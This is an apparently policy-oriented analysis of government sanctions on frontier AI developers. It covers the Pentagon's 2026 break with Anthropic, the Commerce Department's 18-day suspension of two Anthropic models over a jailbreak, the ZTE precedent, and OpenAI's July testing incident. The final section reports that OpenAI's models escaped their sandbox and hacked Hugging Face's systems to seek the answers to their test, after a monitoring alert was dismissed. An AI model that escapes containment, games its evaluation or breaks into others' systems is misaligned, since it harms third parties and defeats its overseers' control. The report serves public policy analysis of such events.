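The larger financial risk is that investors would treat one company's suspension as bad news for the whole industry. The formula for harm from a bank's conviction, T = T₀ + q × Tᵣ, also applies here, where T₀ is the direct harm of the suspension, q is the chance that it ends the AI boom, and Tᵣ is the damage if it does. Furman estimates that the end of the boom would cost about half a per cent of GDP in the first year, or roughly $170 billion. If q were 5 per cent, this would add about $8.5 billion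 to the expected cost, more than Anthropic's sales for the month.

Nobody knows the value of q. AI stocks fell in October after a report that OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year lower than earlier reports had suggested (Wheatley 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). But that report raised doubts about demand for AI in general, while investors would learn little about demand from a suspension for skipping safety tests. A regulator could also reduce the risk by announcing the suspension's end date in advance. Prosecutors and regulators similarly calmed markets before the banks' guilty pleas in 2014.

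These figures don't identify which hospitals, banks or agencies would have no working substitute on the first day of a suspension, and the worst harm might come from a few of them. A regulator would need something like the scorecard that officials drew up for SpaceX, but listing each critical use of a developer's models and whether another company could take it over. The regulator would have to collect this information before any violation, because a company facing suspension would have an incentive to overstate the number of critical uses.

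## What happened when the Pentagon tried to cut off Anthropic?

The American military has already had to replace one AI developer's models. In February 2026 the Pentagon began to remove Claude, Anthropic's model, after the company refused to let the armed forces use it for every lawful purpose. It also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security. The government carried out its threat against a company it relied on, but took about seven months to stop using Claude. Two courts have reached opposite conclusions about the designation.

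### Two limits on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Under that agreement Claude became the first frontier model approved for classified networks, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how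 the military used Claude and could not enforce the limits technically.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, and asked Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of the restrictions. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services, so an exception for Anthropic would have broken a general rule.

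Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the Pentagon needed it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

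President Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February he ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies already using it, such as the Pentagon, six months to stop. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The Pentagon's formal letters, dated 3 March, made Anthropic the first American company to receive such a designation.

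### The argument over control

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the law decide what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the military would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to either limit. A commander can hardly wait for a supplier's answer during an operation. Michael also reported that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to it. Michael argued that because nobody can fully inspect a model, the Pentagon would have to trust a hostile company not to build in hidden behaviour.

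The Pentagon's spokesman said it had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic had ruled out, mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting the limit. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that the military cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of an essential system.

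Anthropic replied that its limits were narrow and that it had never objected to a particular military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic's lawyers argued that the designation was retaliation for the company's public criticism, and that the Pentagon had denied it the chance to respond first that contractors facing ordinary debarment normally get.

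The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to stop buying Claude, and Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier. The argument is a weaker reason to restrict other companies, though some restriction makes sense where a contractor has built Claude into a product it sells to the Pentagon, because cancelling Anthropic's contract would not remove Claude from that product. But Hegseth's announcement would also have stopped a shipbuilder from using Claude in its payroll department.

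### Seven months to stop using Claude

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until about 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. The government needed the company's help to do this. In his order, Trump had threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the phase-out.

American forces were also fighting Iran. Fox News reported that the military confirmed using advanced AI tools in that conflict, with humans making the final decisions. Claude was probably one of those tools, because it was part of the Maven Smart System, a platform run by the software company Palantir that sorts and analyses intelligence, and the Pentagon had only just begun looking for a replacement.

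Officials kept dealing with Anthropic after the designation. On 4 March, the day the company received the letters, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. In April Anthropic offered government agencies its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. Judge Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it.

In June, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). It said that month that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. On 10 September, Michael put the share at "about 90%" and said that all the Maven work had moved months earlier, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by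 October* (2026). On 5 October, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026).

The withdrawal took 220 days from Trump's order and ended about five weeks after the target date. The last third of the work took nearly as long as the first two-thirds, although the officials' percentages may not all measure the same thing. If the National Security Agency was still using Mythos in October, the withdrawal was less complete than it sounded.

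Michael said it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to rely on a single model, whoever made it. He said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both, though he had an obvious reason to praise the replacements. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. But the official blamed features missing from the government systems, such as the ability to build AI agents, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much losing Claude itself mattered.

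Anthropic also gave the court evidence, which the government did not dispute, that it cannot alter or switch off a model once it has delivered it to the Pentagon's systems. A regulator could therefore suspend Anthropic's commercial service without immediately depriving the military of the copies it already has, if the order exempted those copies.

### Two laws, two courts

The Pentagon based its designation on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the use of each in a different court. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national-security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command or weapons. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers a much wider range of information technology, but the Pentagon applied it only to its own purchasing.

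| | Defence code, § 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Request to suspend the designation | Granted, 26 March | Refused, 8 April |
| Judgment | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September |
| Next step | Government's appeal | Anthropic's request for a rehearing |

Judge Lin's March injunction suspended the designation, the government-wide order and Hegseth's ban, but did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. The government appealed without asking for an emergency stay. The judges in Washington refused to intervene. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States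 Department of War*. The military's need for AI usually helps to shield a supplier, but here it made the court more reluctant to interfere with the punishment.

By August the government's case in San Francisco had become much weaker. The whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Michael's main concern was that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but the government no longer claimed to have evidence that the company could do so. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it distrusted Anthropic, which Michael attributed largely to the company's statements in the press.

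Judge Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair hearing, and that Hegseth had no legal power to ban all commercial dealings with the company. She reasoned that officials who really feared sabotage would not have kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic or discussed working together on Mythos. She set aside the designation under the defence code, the ban on commercial dealings and the steps other agencies had taken to carry out Trump's order.

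A week later Michael said that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). He was right about the law, though he sounded as if he was defying the judge. Her judgment did not cover the designation under the Supply Chain Security Act, and the Washington court had declined to suspend that designation.

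The D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to treat the continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). At the hearing in May, both judges had suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the vendor might be enough to justify the designation, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. Every leading model is unpredictable in this sense, so if that reasoning is right, the Pentagon may be able to exclude any leading AI developer that an official distrusts.

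Anthropic made a similar objection on 13 October, when it asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to accept it because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample.

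The government's appeal in the California case was also still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. At the start of December, Anthropic was therefore excluded from Pentagon work, but civilian agencies could still buy its products.

### What did it cost Anthropic?

Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic could have been a severe sanction. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic's computing power and also sell to the military, so the ban, read literally, would have forced each of them to choose between Anthropic and the military. But the Pentagon's formal letters were narrower. Mayer Brown advised contractors that they could still deal with Anthropic outside their defence work.

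Many customers reacted before the lawyers had worked this out. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its non-defence work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court that their members were facing terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. Contractors also had to find out whether they used Claude in Pentagon work and, where the Supply Chain Security Act applied, report any use within three business days. Some would have found it easier to drop Claude altogether.

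Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 per cent and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It made this estimate to persuade a judge, and the injunction stopped most of the measures within a month. A loss of $3 billion would have equalled about 16 days' revenue at the rate Anthropic reached in the third quarter of 2026, although it would have been a much larger share of its revenue in February.

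The restrictions that survived in court cost Anthropic much less. About 16 months of the Pentagon agreement remained when Trump issued his order, worth at most about $140 million if the money was spread evenly. If Anthropic also lost four times that amount in sales to defence contractors, the total would be about $700 million, or roughly 1 per cent of a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The true figure could be higher, because nobody has published Anthropic's sales to contractors.

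The government pointed to Anthropic's growth in the spring as evidence that the designation had done no real harm. Judge Lin gave this little weight, because by then her injunction was protecting the company. This growth is good evidence that Anthropic could survive losing the Pentagon as a customer, but not that it could have survived Hegseth's ban.

### Would the government do the same over safety?

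The case shows that a government will sometimes punish an AI developer its military is using. In the condition for punishing, H + D > T + P + L, most of the terms favoured action. Third-party harm (T) was manageable because other developers could supply similar models within months. By contrast, officials reviewing SpaceX's contracts had found few that they could cancel. The political cost (P) was low for officials because the president himself had ordered the break. Deterring others (D) seems to have mattered, since Judge Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. The government went ahead despite the high legal risk (L).

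The case is much weaker evidence about how the government would enforce a safety law. The Pentagon punished Anthropic in a contract dispute over limits that the company regarded as safety measures, not for breaking a safety rule. A developer that skipped its safety tests but gave the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models would not have this dispute with the military, and defence officials might well ask a regulator to spare it.

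The Pentagon was also both the customer that would suffer from losing Claude and the authority imposing the penalty, so it could give itself six months to prepare. A regulator that finds an imminent danger can't wait that long. Under the FRONTIER Act, the first two emergency orders could last a total of 135 days. At the pace of the 2026 phase-out, the Pentagon would still have had perhaps a quarter or a third of its work left to move when those orders expired.

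## What did the June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models show?

While the Pentagon was still moving its work off Claude, the Commerce Department cut off all users' access to Anthropic's two newest models in one evening. It used an export-control directive, which bars a product from reaching foreign persons without a licence. This is probably the closest any government has come to revoking a frontier developer's licence, although the directive covered only those two models and lasted 18 days.

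### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organisations that defend computer systems. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government about the launch several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

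On Thursday evening Amazon called officials about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that its researchers had found in Fable. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it, so it might have been expected to lobby on the company's behalf. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of Friday differ. Officials said they spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, then sent Anthropic a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

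Lutnick required Anthropic, "until further notice", to apply for a licence before letting any foreign person use either model, as Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed. According to an expert cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), the Commerce Department had never used this power, which lets it control emerging technologies essential to national security.

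Few officials had to agree to the suspension. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export controls, told a House committee in July that a letter of this kind does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, S&P Global (2026) reported. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* reported that the Pentagon's National Security Agency was using Mythos and was among those affected. The Pentagon's reliance on a product is less of an obstacle to sanctions when another department can act without its consent.

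Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June he let Anthropic restore Mythos to about 100 approved American organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable, the model with the stronger safeguards, remained unavailable because anyone could sign up for it. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

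### Why did everyone lose access?

The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The directive also covered foreigners inside the United States, except permanent residents, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. With a month's notice, the company might have built an identity check and kept serving Americans. But officials had already asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model, so they may not have minded that Americans also lost access.

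The directive also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein, a law professor, pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that controls on foreign staff might exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

Using a model over the internet is probably not an export. A user sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. It also notes that one of the rules Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, although his letter covered foreigners everywhere. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing controls did not cover it.

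Despite these doubts, Anthropic obeyed the directive the same evening, while publicly disagreeing with it. Disobeying would have exposed its executives to criminal charges while the courts decided who was right. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended. A weak legal basis makes a threat less credible only if the target is willing to spend months in court, and a company with a new product to sell may prefer to negotiate.

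### How serious was the weakness?

David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's side the day after the shutdown. He said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found the jailbreak, and that Amodei had refused when officials asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. He also said the flaw could help someone make a cyber weapon work. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Nolan (2026) noted in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that it was unclear what evidence the government had. Anthropic said officials had never raised Chinese access with it.

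Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed none of the abilities that made Mythos dangerous. The company tested several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and reported that they could find the same software flaws. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that if every model were recalled over a jailbreak like this one, nearly all new releases by frontier developers would halt.

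Outside experts mostly sided with the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security firm and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Kessler told the House committee that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, was responsible for such assessments. But according to Anthropic, researchers at the centre tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

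The weakness looks minor on this evidence, although much of the evidence comes from Anthropic or from people it showed the report to. Officials also had a complaint that did not depend on how serious the flaw was. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that a prompt fix or a pause would have prevented the episode. A regulator that hears of a possible danger on Thursday night cannot know by Friday how bad it is, and a company that refuses even a short pause makes the regulator's decision harder.

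### What did Anthropic concede?

Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three commitments, which the law firm Spencer Fane quotes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic described its side in more detail the same day.

| Lutnick's letter | Anthropic's post |
|---|---|
| Detect and address security risks proactively | A new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and a team to monitor reports of jailbreaks around the clock |
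| Work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases | Early access for officials to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff to help with the testing, and work on a voluntary industry standard |
| Inform the government of malicious activity | Quick notice of significant jailbreaks and misuse, and threat reports before publication |
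| No equivalent | Staff and computing power for joint research with the government |

Anthropic paid no fine and admitted no offence. Some of the commitments continued work it had been doing with the government for nearly two years, so it is hard to say how much was new. The filter had a definite drawback, because it also blocked more of the harmless requests from people writing and debugging software.

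The deal resembles a deferred prosecution agreement like HSBC's, but it involves no criminal charge or judge and has no end date. Commerce reserved the right to bring the controls back "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane pointed out that the letter set no criteria for doing so and did not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

### Why did the government lift the controls?

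The government gave only a brief explanation for lifting the controls. Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated the risk of diversion "now presented" by the models, and that officials had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to approve Fable and "strengthen America's leadership in AI" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). It was unclear which change or assurance had persuaded officials. In an 18 June letter, four House members from both parties had asked what criteria the department would use to lift the controls and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Two of the four, Obernolte and Lieu, later introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.

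Several outlets attributed the reversal to industry criticism and the fear that foreign competitors would gain ground. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* called this analysis rather than official explanation. The harms commentators described were real, but that does not prove they changed Lutnick's mind.

Customers abroad lost access with at most a few hours' warning. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable. Ordinary contracts offered little help because the 18-day suspension was longer than the outages for which suppliers usually give credits, but shorter than those that let a customer cancel.

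Allied politicians took the suspension as a warning about relying on American models. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said that it is "never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called the shutdown a "wake-up call". The White House was then trying to sell American AI systems abroad through an export programme. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the directive showed the programme's strategy no longer mattered to decision makers. Applications for the programme closed on 30 June, the day Lutnick withdrew the controls, though this may be a coincidence.

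The day after the shutdown, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anyone could download, and advertised it as a model that no border could cut off. The directive can have affected only the timing and advertising of the release, since a developer can't train a model overnight, though Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, treat the release as a response to the directive. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment doubted that foreign competition would worry the US government much, because no other country, including China, was close enough to the United States in data centres or chips.

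A change of negotiator may also have helped. Lutnick addressed his final letter to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, instead of Amodei, whom officials had criticised. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) credited Brown with repairing the relationship through several conversations with Lutnick and the National Cyber Director.

Anthropic had its own reason to settle, because it was preparing to go public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, suggested that open hostility with the administration could have interfered with those plans. This too is a journalist's inference, but it fits Anthropic's decision to build a filter to block the jailbreak while maintaining that it was minor.

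### ZTE in 2018

The Commerce Department had used export controls to stop a large technology company before. In 2017 the Chinese telecoms maker ZTE pleaded guilty to breaking American sanctions by shipping equipment to Iran, and paid about $890 million. The department imposed a seven-year ban on buying American goods, but suspended it as long as ZTE kept its promises. In April 2018 the department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees involved, some of whom had received their full bonuses, and activated the ban.

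ZTE could not make its phones and network equipment without American chips and software. On 9 May it announced that it had ceased its main operations. Four days later President Trump wrote that he was working with President Xi to get the company back into business, saying that too many jobs in China had been lost. He then added that ZTE bought many of its parts from American companies and linked the matter to trade talks with China.

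In June the department replaced the ban with a settlement. ZTE paid a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and senior managers, and accepted compliance monitors chosen by the department for ten years. The department lifted the ban on 13 July, about three months after imposing it. The Senate had voted to restore it, but Congress dropped the provision from the final law.

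ZTE's ban was a severe sanction because it stopped the company's business. The threat should have been believable, since the offence was proven, the penalty was fixed in advance and the breach was clear. Officials did impose the ban, but the president then reversed it, publicly citing harm to third parties and relations with another state. A company that expects officials to act firmly still has to consider whether the president will reverse their decision a month later.

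ZTE and Anthropic both had to accept closer supervision to resume business. The ban on ZTE lasted about five times as long as the one on Anthropic's models, even though it did far more damage to the company. One possible reason is that much of that damage fell on workers and customers outside the United States, but two cases are too few to establish that.

### How severe was the suspension?

Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, and the directive did not stop the company from training new ones. Claude Code, its coding product, ran on the older models. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) estimated during the ban that Anthropic's expected revenue had barely changed but that the chance of a share sale by May 2027 had fallen from about 88 to 78 per cent. The sale went ahead in November.

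Suppose a developer earns $60 billion a year, a fifth of it from its newest model. If the government suspended everything the developer sells for 18 days, the developer would lose about $3 billion. If the government suspended only the newest model, and its users switched to an older one at half the price, the developer would lose about $300 million. The second case is closer to what happened to Anthropic, whose newest models cost twice as much to use as the previous best. But Fable had been on sale for only three days, so its share of revenue was probably below a fifth.

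The suspension also did little harm to third parties because the model was so new. Few customers can have rebuilt their work around Fable between Tuesday and Friday, and most could go back to the model they had used on Monday. The same directive against a model that hospitals and banks had relied on for a year would have done much more harm. The June suspension is therefore good evidence that a government will pull a new release, but much weaker evidence that it would withdraw an established product or close a company.

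### Easy to impose, hard to sustain?

The episode may show that severe sanctions on AI developers are credible, because the government imposed something close to one about a day after it heard of a problem. It acted on doubtful legal authority against a company valued at nearly $1 trillion, ten days after the executive order disclaimed mandatory licensing. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "disproportionate regulatory action" over its stance on AI safety, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

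The opposite interpretation is that such sanctions last only until the damage is felt. David Linthicum, a technology analyst, told Fortune in the first days of the suspension that the two sides would make up within 48 hours and then repeat the dispute six weeks later. The settlement took longer than he predicted, but he was right that neither side wanted a long fight.

The two readings concern different things, and both could be right. A company thinking of breaking a rule has to estimate the chance of a suspension, *p*, and how many days it would last, *d*. If each day costs the company *c*, its expected loss is

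*p* × *d* × *c*

A hypothetical company sells $100 million a day and would gain $500 million by skipping a month of tests. With a 10 per cent chance of a suspension that lasts 135 days, the length of the first two orders under the FRONTIER Act, its expected loss is $1.35 billion and it should run the tests. If it expects officials to give way after 18 days, the expected loss falls to $180 million and skipping the tests is more profitable. The June suspension probably raised most developers' estimates of *p*, the chance of being suspended, but it gave them little reason to expect a large *d*, the length of the suspension.

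That second lesson is less certain than it looks, because Anthropic gave the government much of what it asked for. IAPP reported that Sacks had said at the start that the issue "should be easily resolved" and that it was up to Anthropic to act. If officials always meant to lift the controls once the company fixed the flaw, the 18 days were simply the time the fix and the negotiations took. Other developers cannot infer from them how long the government would have kept the controls in place if Anthropic had refused.

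## Does a national-security framing protect AI developers or expose them?

Officials in Washington now talk about advanced AI as a matter of national security, and people disagree about whether this makes severe punishment of developers more or less likely. Some expect a government that is racing a rival to spare its own leading companies. Axios reported that in May 2026 President Trump postponed an executive order that would have created a voluntary reporting system for new models, because he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. If he hesitated over voluntary reporting, he seems unlikely to approve a long suspension. Britain also gave national security as its reason for dropping the bribery inquiry into BAE.

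Others expect a security label to make punishment more likely, because it gives the executive stronger powers and more reason to use them. In June, the Commerce Department cut off two Anthropic models without having to prove an offence and with little risk of prompt court review.

A security framing affects both sides of the condition for punishing, H + D > T + P + L. It raises T and P, because the state would share the loss if a rival caught up and officials would be blamed. It lowers L, because judges are reluctant to second-guess the executive on security. It also raises H, the harm that a sanction prevents, but only if an enemy could exploit the danger. A company might therefore be exposed when its conduct appears to help a foreign power, and protected when its conduct endangers the public in some other way. OpenAI's accident in July 2026 was of the second kind.

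### The July break-ins

OpenAI had deliberately reduced its models' safeguards to test how well the models could hack. They were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they escaped onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had told them to attack another company. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, they had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test.

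Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. The models had taken some internal data and four private code repositories, and had got into accounts on other companies' services. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that a monitoring tool had alerted the company to suspicious activity on 27 June, and that the staff on call had decided the test could continue. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said their own models had hacked real systems during testing.

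### What did the federal government do?

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's top technology adviser, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation (Rozen, 2026, *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*). When reporters asked Trump about controls on AI the following week, he answered that whoever "wins with AI" would win, and that he knew many of the people involved. "I don't want to restrict them from doing great work here," he said, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Reveals if He's Looking at AI Controls*.

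Congress responded mostly with inquiries. The House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) requested a briefing on 31 July, citing concern that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect the attack as it happened. In September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation and demanded internal communications by 1 October. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he also accused the company of giving outside investigators too little information. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act both appeared within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, but neither has passed.

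By early December, no federal agency appears to have fined OpenAI, charged it or formally ordered it to do anything over the break-ins. OpenAI voluntarily paused some of its work on new models and delayed the release of one called Astra.

KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry, of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, to imagine that a foreign state had carried out the same intrusion. He said that Americans would probably call it cyber-espionage, and that an indictment or sanctions would eventually follow. The harm to Hugging Face would be the same in both cases, but the comparison is a weaker guide to what prosecutors could prove. The federal law against hacking punishes people who break into computers knowingly or intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted its models to do this. A prosecutor would have to show that someone there knew what was happening or deliberately avoided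 finding out. The alert of 27 June might help prove this, though staff who misjudge an alert are more likely to have been careless than to have committed a crime.

### Why did California's law not apply?

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days. An incident qualifies only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Models under test carried out the break-in, which injured nobody, so the law did not require OpenAI to report it. Even if it had, the maximum penalty for failing to report would have been $1 million. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considered it strong but that the work was not finished.

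The gap exists partly because legislators expected a finished model to cause a disaster after release. Peter Wallich, who used to work for Britain's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini (*OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, 2026) that most existing rules do not cover what developers do with models internally.

State officials turned to older, more general laws. In late August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls had broken the state's consumer protection laws (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*), and other attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents. On 29 September, a public-interest group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued in California, arguing that OpenAI's employees or officers had caused the intrusion with "actual knowledge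 or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI said the suit was without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and of misleading the public about its testing, which he said broke the state's Unfair Competition Law. According to the complaint, as reported in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents in testing more than 80 times, and it answered a September subpoena from Bonta with mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

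Bonta wants the court to fine OpenAI $2,500 per violation, order it to change its practices, and make it give up any profits from those practices. The total fine depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 incidents, the fines would come to $200,000, which OpenAI earned in about two minutes at its October rate. If it counted 10 million misled Californian users, they would come to $25 billion, or half a year's revenue. A judge is very unlikely to go that far, so the order on OpenAI's practices is probably the more serious threat. It could restrict how the company tests models. A Californian law passed last year also bars OpenAI from arguing in its defense that the AI acted on its own.

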